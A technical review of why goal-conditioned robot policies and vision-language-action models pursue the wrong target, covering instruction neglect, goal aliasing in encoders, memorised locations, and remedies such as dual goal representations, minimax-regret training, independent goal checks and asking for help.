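A robot has to match the object named in its instruction to something in its camera image. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the probe from the instruction to the image. They divided each image into patches and trained a linear probe to predict, from the network's activity at one patch, whether that patch showed the requested object or another candidate. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

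Researchers compared a world-action model that mostly ignored instructions with a version further trained on scenes that paired the same starting image with several different tasks. Averaged over all probed layers and positions, probe accuracy was 51.5% for the first model and 77.5% for the second. So a probe on the instruction can be nearly perfect in one policy that neglects its instructions, while a probe on the image is close to chance in another. Testers who report that a target is "encoded" therefore need to specify where in the model they found it.

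Ji and colleagues still found a usable trace of the instruction in the image activity. They suppose that each object's activity includes a visual part, plus a tag P if the object is the familiar one and a tag I if the instruction names it. Let A be a new target, B the familiar one, and x_{j,i} the activity at object i when the instruction names j. Then

I = ½[(x_{A,A} − x_{A,B}) − (x_{B,A} − x_{B,B})].

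Everything that stays the same under both instructions cancels, including the objects' appearance and P. This leaves only the effect of naming one object instead of the other.

On picking tasks from LIBERO-CF, a model called OpenWAM touched the requested object in 7.0% of trials and succeeded in 3.8%. When the researchers amplified I at the requested object, without retraining, contact rose to 80.0% and success to 53.0%. Moving the familiar object's tag to the requested object worked about as well, with contact at 84.0% and success at 50.8%.

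This is better evidence of neglect than a probe's score, because changing the signal changed what the robot did. If the two instructions had produced identical activity, the signal would have been zero and there would have been nothing to amplify. The experiment shows that the policy responds to this signal when it is strong enough, but not that the policy could have located the object without help, because the researchers have to know which patches show the requested object.

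### Following the instruction to an old location

In some of these errors, the policy uses its instruction, but not to locate the requested object in the scene. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed to tell two habits apart. In one test, they left a LIBERO-Object scene unchanged but requested a different object, which was not where it had been when the policy learned to fetch it. A robot that follows the scene should go to the original target, while one that has memorised a location for each name should go to the requested object's old position.

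Three of the six VLAs tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, followed the scene. The others, π0, π0-FAST and in most trials π0.5, went to the requested object's old position. The instruction controlled where these arms went, so it would be misleading to say they ignored it. This isn't aliasing either, because different object names sent the arms to different places.

This complicates the result for π0.5 in *Encoded but Not in Control*, which attributes the failures to a preference for the scene's original target. A robot that goes by memorised locations will also pick up the original target if that target is now where the requested object used to be. This may account for some of the 86.5%, but we can't tell how much from the two studies' figures because they used different combinations of scenes and requests.

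Earlier demonstrations by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, fit both habits. They told a policy to put the salad dressing in the basket after removing the dressing from the scene. The arm moved to the usual position and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or meaningless letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before and picked up the dressing.

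The trial with the meaningless string supports the neglect explanation, because the scene alone was enough to start the familiar task. The trials with the missing dressing are harder to interpret, because either the scene or the name could have triggered a memorised location. These are individual examples and do not show how often such errors occur. The drop in π0.5's success with random sentences suggests that Zhou and colleagues overstate their case when they call behaviour largely insensitive to language. Their evidence on location is clearer. Moving an object by more than 0.2 simulator units reduced success to zero for OpenVLA and π0, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4.

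Zhang and colleagues then showed that π0.5 often registers where the object is. They moved the requested object in 200 trials, and the gripper reached it in 29. Information from the instruction can reach the actions through image tokens that have attended to the object's name, or directly from the instruction's tokens. Blocking the first route reduced the successes from 29 to none, while blocking the second raised them to 64. The same instruction was therefore steering the arm towards the object through the first route and towards its old position through the second.

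In unchanged scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would not reveal that the other route causes harm. Guidance of the kind Fang and colleagues propose amplifies the effects of both routes. Zhang and colleagues instead amplified the effect of the direct route and subtracted that of the other. On a larger set of trials with moved objects, this raised π0.5's rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and its task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

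### Instructions about how to move

Robots can also neglect instructions about how to reach a target, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five VLAs on these how-level instructions in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected failed attempts at simulated tasks and had another model watch each one and write a correction. They then reran each attempt with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no advice and a new random seed.

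For the three general-purpose VLAs, corrections rescued 12.8% of the failures, inverted corrections rescued 11.8%, and a retry rescued 28.2%. The corrected runs kept the original seed, so part of the retry's advantage may come from its new seed. This does not affect the comparison between corrections and inverted corrections, which suggests that the policies made almost no use of the corrections' content.

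Success is an indirect measure, so Park and colleagues also compared the gripper's paths under opposite corrections. When one correction called for a movement to the left and the other to the right, they checked whether the first path lay further left. It did in about 53% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers suspected that the training data were responsible, because each demonstration has one instruction that stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries the object. They added a sentence describing the movement in each segment of 43,771 demonstrations and trained the models further. The gripper then moved in the specified direction in about 84% of cases. Control models given the same amount of training with the original instructions stayed at about 53%.

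The improvement was narrow. In a new test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the instruction indicated which side was open. Every successful attempt, including those by the retrained models, passed over the barrier. On tests that specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, the retrained models followed the instruction about as often as expected by chance. Phrases specifying part of an object were rare in the added sentences, which mostly described directions.

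This study is consistent with neglect but does not establish it. "Move left" and "move right" led to nearly the same behaviour, which a merged code would also produce, and the researchers did not probe whether the models' representations kept the two apart. They found that corrections received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the task instruction, depending on the model, but even the models that gave corrections plenty of attention made little use of them. The retraining could have separated merged codes or taught the policies to use codes that were already distinct.

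### Telling the failures apart

The table below adds memorised locations and execution failures to the earlier comparison of probe and swap results. It also shows the behaviour an observer would see.

| Failure | Identity probe | Swapping the two codes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder aliasing | At chance | No change, though codes for other goals redirect the robot | Skilled pursuit of the alias, or of whichever merged goal the scene suggests |
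| Conditioning neglect | Well above chance | Little or no redirection, and codes for other goals do not help | Skilled pursuit of the scene's familiar target under most instructions |
| Memorised location | Well above chance | Robot goes to the other object's old position | Skilled reach to where the requested object used to be |
| Execution failure | Well above chance | Robot heads for the other target | Robot approaches the right target but does not finish the task |

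The swap test has to record where the robot goes, because a change in behaviour counts as redirection only if the robot moves towards the goal whose code the tester inserted. Random sentences lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object by a third, but a policy can get worse at its usual task without pursuing a new one.

Replacing the instruction text is a crude swap test for a policy that reads the whole instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, replacing the target does little to redirect the π0.5 model on LIBERO-Object. The same model succeeds on 98.0% of LIBERO-Goal trials, where only the instruction identifies the task. The policy's neglect of the instruction therefore varies with the task suite, and a tester who swapped instructions only in LIBERO-Goal would miss it.

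A robot may pursue the wrong target because its codes for the two targets differ too little for the policy to use, or because the policy neglects the difference. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because amplifying the difference, as Ji and colleagues did, could improve behaviour in both cases. It would help to compare the size of the difference with the sizes of differences that the policy does respond to, as suggested earlier for nearly equal codes.

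### When both failures occur together

Neglect can hide a merger. Suppose the office robot ignores its commands and always follows the right-hand corridor because of how that corridor looks. If its encoder has also merged the kitchen with the reception desk, nobody will notice, because the robot goes to neither. An engineer who fixed the neglect would then find that the robot turns left correctly but confuses those two destinations.

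If the robot neglects the instruction, the error should take it to the familiar target, whereas merged goal representations should take it to one particular alias, which may be unfamiliar. Strengthening the instruction should reduce errors from neglect but not those from merging.

Fang and colleagues' trials with a real robot include a possible example. One scene had three identical cans of corn, on the table, on a plate and in a bowl, and the familiar task was to take the one on the table. When told to take the can from the bowl, the robot went for the one on the plate in five of ten trials and never for the one on the table. With guidance, it still went for the one on the plate in four of ten. In the scene with three cups, by contrast, the robot went for the familiar middle cup in nearly all its errors.

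The codes for "in the bowl" and "on the plate" might be too similar for the policy to distinguish. The robot could equally have trouble telling a bowl from a plate in its camera image. Ten trials per instruction are too few to show much, but probing the codes for the two phrases and swapping them would help to decide between these explanations.

Both failures could also occur with unfamiliar objects. The probes in *Encoded but Not in Control* covered objects that the policies had learned to fetch in at least one scene of LIBERO-Object. In CF-OOD, the requested objects were absent from the LIBERO training data, and π0.5 touched them in only 20.7% of trials. Its general training had probably given it distinct codes for most of their names, but the behavioural results cannot confirm this, because an encoder that gave an unfamiliar object a familiar object's code would produce much the same scores.

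### The effect of familiarity

In these benchmarks, the policy has practised the familiar task many times in the scene and the instructed task rarely or never. A robot that chooses the familiar task may therefore be ignoring the instruction, or it may not have learned how to carry it out in that scene.

LIBERO-Object removes part of this difference. Each object is the usual target in one of the ten scenes, so the policy has learned every name and how to pick up every object. For example, the alphabet soup is the usual target in one scene and the cream cheese in another, and both scenes contain both items. But the policy has not practised responding to an object's name in a scene where another object is the usual target. The object's position and the movements needed to reach it may also be new.

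An experiment by Fang and colleagues shows how much one or two demonstrations can matter. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and zero, one or two of each alternative, then tested it ten times on each of four alternatives.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
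| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

In the last row, success without guidance had risen from 7.5% to 55%, even though the familiar task still had ten times as many demonstrations. The two demonstrations of the new task may have taught the robot the path to a new place, or that this scene allows more than one task, but the experiment does not separate these effects. They are unlikely to have taught it to grasp a cup, which it could already do.

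Unequal numbers of demonstrations also make it harder to rule out a merger from behaviour. If 20 demonstrations of the familiar task and one of each of two alternatives shared a code, an ideal imitation policy would choose the familiar task in 20 of 22 cases, or 91%, which is in the range of the neglect results. With distinct codes, an ideal policy would follow even a rare instruction, but a real network may need more than one example to learn to do so.

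A fairer test would train a policy equally often on several tasks in each of many scenes and hold out a few combinations of instruction and scene. Neglect should then cause errors across most of the held-out instructions. A merger should cause errors on the same pair of requests in every scene that contains both objects, including training scenes.

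## Training and design changes that keep goals apart

A goal encoder should give morning and evening photographs of the kitchen the same code, and give the laboratory a different one. Training the encoder to ignore small differences may give both rooms the same code, but if it is trained to register them, it may give every photograph of the kitchen its own code, and the policy then has to learn the same route many times.

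### Describing a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* defines an ideal compromise, which describes a goal by how long the agent would need to reach it from every possible state. The dual representation of a goal g is the function

s ↦ d*(s,g),

where d* is the temporal distance. If every action has a single outcome, d* is the number of steps on the shortest route. More generally it is log_γ V*(s,g), where V* is the best achievable value when the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival.

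The paper proves that this description is sufficient, meaning that some policy that reads only the state and the description is optimal for every goal. For each action, the policy looks up the distance to the goal from every state the action could lead to, then picks the action with the highest average γ^distance. Suppose the kitchen is six steps left of the junction and γ is 0.9. A left turn leaves five steps and scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while a right turn leaves seven and scores 0.48, so the robot turns left.

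The second result, noise invariance, assumes that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state and that the agent succeeds by reaching the goal's underlying state. Two photographs of the same state then have the same description, because the lighting in the goal photograph does not affect the calculated distance.

An exact dual representation cannot alias two different underlying states. The kitchen is at distance 0 from itself, and every other place is at least one step away from it, so no other place can have the same list of distances. Aliasing becomes possible when the representation is approximated. The proofs assume discrete states and actions and exact optimal distances, which a real robot does not have. The practical method estimates values from recorded runs as an inner product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) and uses φ(g), usually 256 numbers, to represent the goal. During training, a state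 counts as the goal only if its observation is identical to the goal's. The reward therefore does not identify the morning and evening kitchens as the same place, and the network has to generalise from one to the other.

The researchers tested the codes on 13 simulated tasks with numerical observations, using three learning algorithms. Replacing the raw goal with the codes raised average success from 34% to 41% with GCIVL, from 33% to 39% with contrastive RL, and from 20% to 23% with an imitation method. The largest gains were on tasks with cubes. With GCIVL, success at moving a single cube rose from 52% to 89%. Success at dribbling a ball to a target fell from 47% to 31%. When the researchers added random noise to the test goals in three environments, the dual codes were more robust than the raw goals.

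These results show that the codes are useful, but not that they work by keeping goals apart. In a separate test on Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button flips its own light and its neighbours', the researchers gave the agent exact distances from 64 random boards. The agent learned much faster than with the original boards. Both kinds of code identified every board uniquely, so the gain must have come from the form of the information. Exact distances brought no such gain in the maze study of goal codes, perhaps because the puzzle agent also used them to represent its current state.

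### Merging goals on purpose

Some encoders are designed to merge different goals, so that a skill learned for one can serve another. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cook who can dice carrots and is told to dice a radish. The finished dishes look different, but the change from start to finish is similar.

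Bisimulation is an older method of grouping states. Two states belong together if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues apply this to pairs of a state and a goal, which they call tasks. One encoder, φ(s,g), represents the task, and another, ψ, represents single states. Training encourages them to satisfy

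ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s,g),

so the task's code acts as the difference between where the agent is and where it should end up. At test time, the policy receives ψ(s) for its own state and the task code from an analogous example. It never sees an image of its own goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, this method did better than other self-supervised ways of learning representations.

Suppose the second and third floors of the office building have the same layout. The trip from the landing to the kitchen could then have the same task code on both floors. This merger is useful because the robot can see which floor it is on and use one skill for both. It becomes aliasing if an operator on the second floor wants the robot to go to the third-floor kitchen and demonstrates the task with a trip recorded on the third floor. The code contains only "from the landing to the kitchen", so the robot drives to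 the second-floor kitchen.

When two merged tasks start from different states, so that φ(s,g) = φ(s′,g′), the policy can still use the state to choose the right action for each. But if they start from the same state and φ(s,g) = φ(s,g′), the policy receives the same input for both goals, so it cannot tell which action to take when the goals need different actions in s.

The strict definition of bisimulation avoids this second case, but a common simplification does not. The strict definition compares all actions, which is hard to compute, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train with a distance that follows only the actions a policy takes. When each action has a single outcome, it is

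D(s₁,g₁; s₂,g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ D(s₁′,g₁; s₂′,g₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the immediate rewards and s₁′ and s₂′ the next states. Take a junction with the kitchen ten steps to the left and the laboratory ten steps to the right, and a policy that takes the shortest route to each. Both trips bring nine rewards of 0 and then a reward of 1, so the distance between the two tasks is zero, although they need opposite turns. The strict definition would also compare what a left turn does for each task. It leaves the kitchen nine steps away and the laboratory eleven, so the two tasks would not belong together.

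This is the same gap between values and actions that Hyeon and colleagues found in state-dependent encoders. It follows from the ideal distance, which a trained network only approximates. The improved results suggest that such ties did not ruin performance on the tasks tested, but testers using this method should check pairs of goals that are about equally far away.

### Features that depend on the task

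If an encoder merges goals because its code is too short, one remedy is to add features. Auto-regressive task encoding, which Cetin and colleagues developed for forward-backward representations, makes better use of the same number of features by choosing later features based on the earlier part of the code.

The method divides the code z into blocks. The first block is an ordinary average of the reward against fixed features, z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)]. The features for the second block can depend on the first, so

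z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s,z₁)],

and those for the third can depend on both z₁ and z₂. Intuitively, once the first block shows that the target is in the right-hand corridor, the second can use features that distinguish the rooms there.

In the earlier example with four equally likely states, three fixed features separated A from B but left C and D merged. The auto-regressive version keeps the first two features but makes the third depend on the sign of the first number in the code. The third feature is (1, −1, 0, 0) if that number is positive and (0, 0, 1, −1) if it is negative.

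| Goal | First block | Third feature | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| B | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| C | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| D | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |

Three numbers now separate all four goals. The code is still finite, so by Ollivier's argument it must merge some reward functions, but training has more freedom over which ones. Cetin and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, two blocks are enough to approximate any continuous way of encoding tasks that gives the zero reward a code of zero, whereas fixed features allow only linear encodings. Training is noisier, though, partly because Cetin and colleagues used one task code per batch of data. In early tests, using several codes per batch slightly lowered final performance.

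Their test of spatial precision used Jaco, a simulated robot arm that had to reach eight target positions. An episode lasted 250 steps, and each step with the gripper close to the target earned a reward of about 1. The table gives the average score for codes of three lengths.

| Length of code | Fixed features | Auto-regressive, 4 blocks | Auto-regressive, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
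| 128 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 71.8 |
| 256 | 49.5 | 82.9 | 80.9 |

Cetin and colleagues' 15% relative gain came with four blocks and a code of length 128, the length at which fixed features scored best. Eight blocks gave no gain at that length. The much larger gain at length 256 is measured against a fixed-feature score that was lower and varied widely between runs. Adding features was therefore not a reliable remedy by itself.

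A change to how the policy learns from recorded data mattered more, raising the score with fixed features from 33.3 to 72.2 at length 128. Cetin and colleagues find it surprising that auto-regressive features had only a moderate effect, given how many more encodings the method allows. They suggest that limited exploration in the training data or the simplicity of the environments may have held the agents back. The experiment did not measure whether any two targets had shared a code, so the arm may have improved for other reasons.

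### Training on cases that tell goals apart

New training data can separate goals that the old data left merged, as with the lift's buttons. But engineers often do not know in advance which cases are missing, and a rare case in the data may have little effect on the average score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find such cases automatically. A policy's regret in a given environment is the best score any policy could get there minus the score this policy gets. Standard training maximises the average score over a fixed distribution of environments. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, while a second algorithm, the adversary, searches for environments where regret is high.

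In one of the paper's test environments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Going to the corner is a proxy goal because it usually earns the same reward as going to the cheese. The two goals differ only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose these mazes make up a share α of training, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when a policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, training could accept a policy that pursues only the corner. By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the available mazes.

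This guarantee holds only if the distinguishing mazes are available for training and the reward in them correctly reflects the intended goal.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. In two of the worlds, standard training led to goal misgeneralization until α reached about 10%. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method avoided this at 1%. The most advanced method, which edited existing levels and used the best possible score in each, generalized well in all three worlds at every nonzero α tested. When the edits could create distinguishing levels, this kind of method worked even if the original training data contained none.

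The level-editing method did not always help. A realistic agent has to estimate the best possible score in a level, for example from the highest score it has achieved there. In a world with keys and chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance, so this estimate was misleading, and the level-editing method did worse than standard training.

When distinguishing levels were rare in training, the agents scored well on the proxy goal in those levels, which confirms that standard training produced goal misgeneralization. The same check for goal aliasing would take the trips the robot made when told "kitchen" and score them as though the command had been "laboratory".

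This work concerns proxies for a reward. The agents received no commands, and the experiments did not test goal encoders. The idea extends naturally if the adversary can also choose the command. If one command in a hundred is to go to the kitchen, sending the robot to the laboratory on those commands lowers average success by only one percentage point. An adversary would choose the kitchen command far more often, so the error would dominate training.

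But this works only if training can change the encoder. Suppose a frozen encoder gives the kitchen and the laboratory the same code, and a robot that otherwise drives perfectly goes to the laboratory with probability p. Its regret is 1 − p on laboratory commands and p on kitchen commands. Worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.5, so minimax-regret training would teach the robot to choose at random. For an operator who asks for the laboratory 99 times in 100, success would fall to 50%, from the 99% the robot would achieve by always going to the laboratory.

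### Harder negatives and missed goals

In the earlier Sokoban calculation, an encoder that reads only the walls brought the contrastive loss for a batch of 256 candidates down to about 0.01. If just one of the 255 negatives comes from the same maze as the matched pair, that encoder gives the negative the same score as the correct match. Its loss is then at least log(2 + 254e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.70, so learning where the boxes are can reduce the loss by about 60 times as much as before.

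The negatives that Ziarko and colleagues take from the same run work this way, as do the goals with matching arm positions that Tian and colleagues use. Stabilised contrastive learning uses large batches, which make such negatives more likely to appear by chance. It is difficult to choose negatives that are hard for the right reason. A second photograph of the kitchen in different light is a very hard negative for the first, but training the encoder to separate them would make it encode the lighting.

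An agent's own failures are another source of difficult cases. When a robot sent to the kitchen ends up in the laboratory, hindsight relabelling records the trip as a successful trip to the laboratory. Goal-conditioned supervised learning trains the robot to imitate these relabelled trips, so it discards the original goal. If the robot never reaches the kitchen, the kitchen never appears as a goal in its training examples.

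Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, keep this information by using each trip twice. Their network estimates q(s,a,g), the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to goal g, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For the relabelled goal, training pushes the estimate towards 1. For the original goal, the loss at step t of a trip with final step T is

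γ^(T−t) · H(q(s_t,a_t,g), p(s_T,g)),

where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when its two arguments agree. The target p(s_T,g) comes from a separate similarity function that estimates how close the final state is to the original goal. It learns this from which states lie near one another on recorded trips, so nobody has to supply a measure of distance.

Suppose the robot turns right after a kitchen command and ends up in the laboratory, and the similarity function scores the two rooms at 0.05. The relabelled trip pushes the estimate for a right turn towards 1 when the goal is the laboratory, and the missed goal pushes it towards 0.05 when the goal is the kitchen. A network that has merged the goals can give only one estimate for both. Leaving aside the discount and a regularising term, its average loss over the two examples cannot fall below about 0.69. With separate estimates the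 loss could fall to about 0.10, so training strongly favours separating the goals.

In tests with discrete and continuous actions, this method matched or outperformed leading methods that imitate relabelled trips or use hindsight replay, and negative feedback helped more as learning progressed. Zhang and colleagues were trying to correct biased habits, not merged codes, so their results do not show how often the feedback would separate aliased goals. The feedback would also do harm if the similarity function confused the same two rooms. For example, if the function rated the laboratory 0.95 as a substitute for the kitchen, the agent would be rewarded for turning the wrong way.

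### Giving the policy the raw goal as well

A simple safeguard is to give the policy the original photograph or instruction alongside the code, so that it computes π(a|s,ψ(g),g). The policy then still has access to whatever the encoder discards, and can keep the benefits of a well-organised code.

Two tasks in *Dual Goal Representations* may not be evidence for this design, even though agents did better with raw goal images than with learned codes. In both tasks, a robot arm had to press buttons to match an image of a solved puzzle. Agents given the raw image succeeded on 22% and 65% of trials, while every learned code tested scored 0%. The successful agents stacked the goal image with the current camera view and processed them together from the first layer. When separate networks processed the two images, agents with the raw image also scored 0%. The failure therefore seems to come from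 encoding the goal separately from the state, and a policy that received the raw image through its own separate network might do no better. The paper compares raw goals with codes but not with a combination of the two.

A policy with access to the raw goal photograph may still ignore it and rely on the code if the code is enough for nearly all training commands. A critic that reads only the merged code would still rate the same actions best for both rooms. Engineers can check whether the policy uses the photograph by swapping it while leaving the code unchanged. The raw goal also brings back the irrelevant detail that the encoder was meant to remove, and raw goals were the less robust input in the noise test.

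When the list of goals is fixed, a simpler option is to add an arbitrary but distinct vector for each goal. In the maze study, random vectors worked about as well as informative ones. They don't help with goals outside the list, and someone still has to match each command to the right vector.

### Checking the goal independently

Another approach is to try to catch the errors that occur if the encoder merges goals, rather than to prevent the merging. When the robot stops, a separate system compares the robot's location with what the operator asked for.

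The comparison must not depend on the encoder that caused the error. Suppose the check is a function c(s,ψ(g)) that estimates whether state s satisfies goal g. If the kitchen and the laboratory have the same code, then

c(laboratory, ψ(kitchen)) = c(laboratory, ψ(laboratory)),

so a robot in the laboratory passes the check for the kitchen exactly as it would for the laboratory. Training the check for longer makes this worse, because it becomes more reliable at approving arrivals at the laboratory. A check that measures the distance between the codes of the reached state and the goal has the same flaw.

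A separately trained encoder avoids this if it distinguishes the two rooms. Suppose it rejects 90% of wrong arrivals, averaged over all pairs of rooms, and the robot goes to the laboratory on 95 of 100 kitchen commands. If the encoder's rejection rate for this pair is average, it catches about 85 of the 95 errors, but if it also merges the kitchen and the laboratory, it catches none.

A check with separate weights may still merge the same goals as the encoder it checks. The similarity function that Zhang and colleagues use could serve as such a check, since its parameters are separate from those that choose the actions, but it learns from the same trips. If the recordings give the first encoder no training signal to separate the two lift landings, they give a second encoder none either. If each encoder independently merged 1% of pairs, both would merge the same pair in only one case in 10,000.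 With shared training data, the figure could be close to one in 100.

The check is safer if it uses a different kind of information. The robot could read the sign on the door, or compare its position with the room's coordinates on a floor plan. The check should start from the operator's original command, not from a summary or an embedding of it. Even a perfect check works only after the robot has arrived, which is soon enough for a delivery but too late if the robot has already thrown something away.

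### Asking for help

An agent that could tell it was likely to go wrong might stop and ask before acting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues in which agents detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert for the best action, though asking carries a penalty. The paper mentions this approach as an alternative when no environment that distinguishes the goals is available before deployment. The lift is such a case if nobody can let the robot press the buttons before deployment.

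Asking for clarification may not help with goal aliasing if the robot asks only when its own estimate of success is low. Suppose the robot loses 10 units for a wrong trip and 1 unit for a question. If it estimates a 95% chance of success, it expects to lose 0.5 units by going ahead, so it does not ask. But if "kitchen" has the laboratory's code and the robot succeeds on only 5% of kitchen commands, its real expected loss is 9.5 units. Because its estimate comes from the merged code, the robot still does not ask.

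A detector of unfamiliar situations can fail for the same reason. The corridor looks normal, and a photograph of a kitchen the robot has never seen gets the same code as a room it has visited thousands of times. To flag the new kitchen, the detector would have to examine the photograph before the encoder processes it, but then it would also flag a familiar kitchen with a new table. It would still miss two trained goals that the encoder had merged, since photographs of both are familiar.

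Asking for clarification should work better when merging the goals leaves the policy undecided, as with an imitation policy trained on trips split evenly between the two rooms. The agent would ask at the junction, but it would do so as often after a laboratory command as after a kitchen command.

The robot also has to use the expert's answer properly. An expert who sees a kitchen command and replies "turn left" solves the problem for that trip. But if the robot adds the answer to its training data under the code that the kitchen and laboratory share, and training leaves the encoder unchanged, it will also become more likely to turn left when sent to the laboratory.
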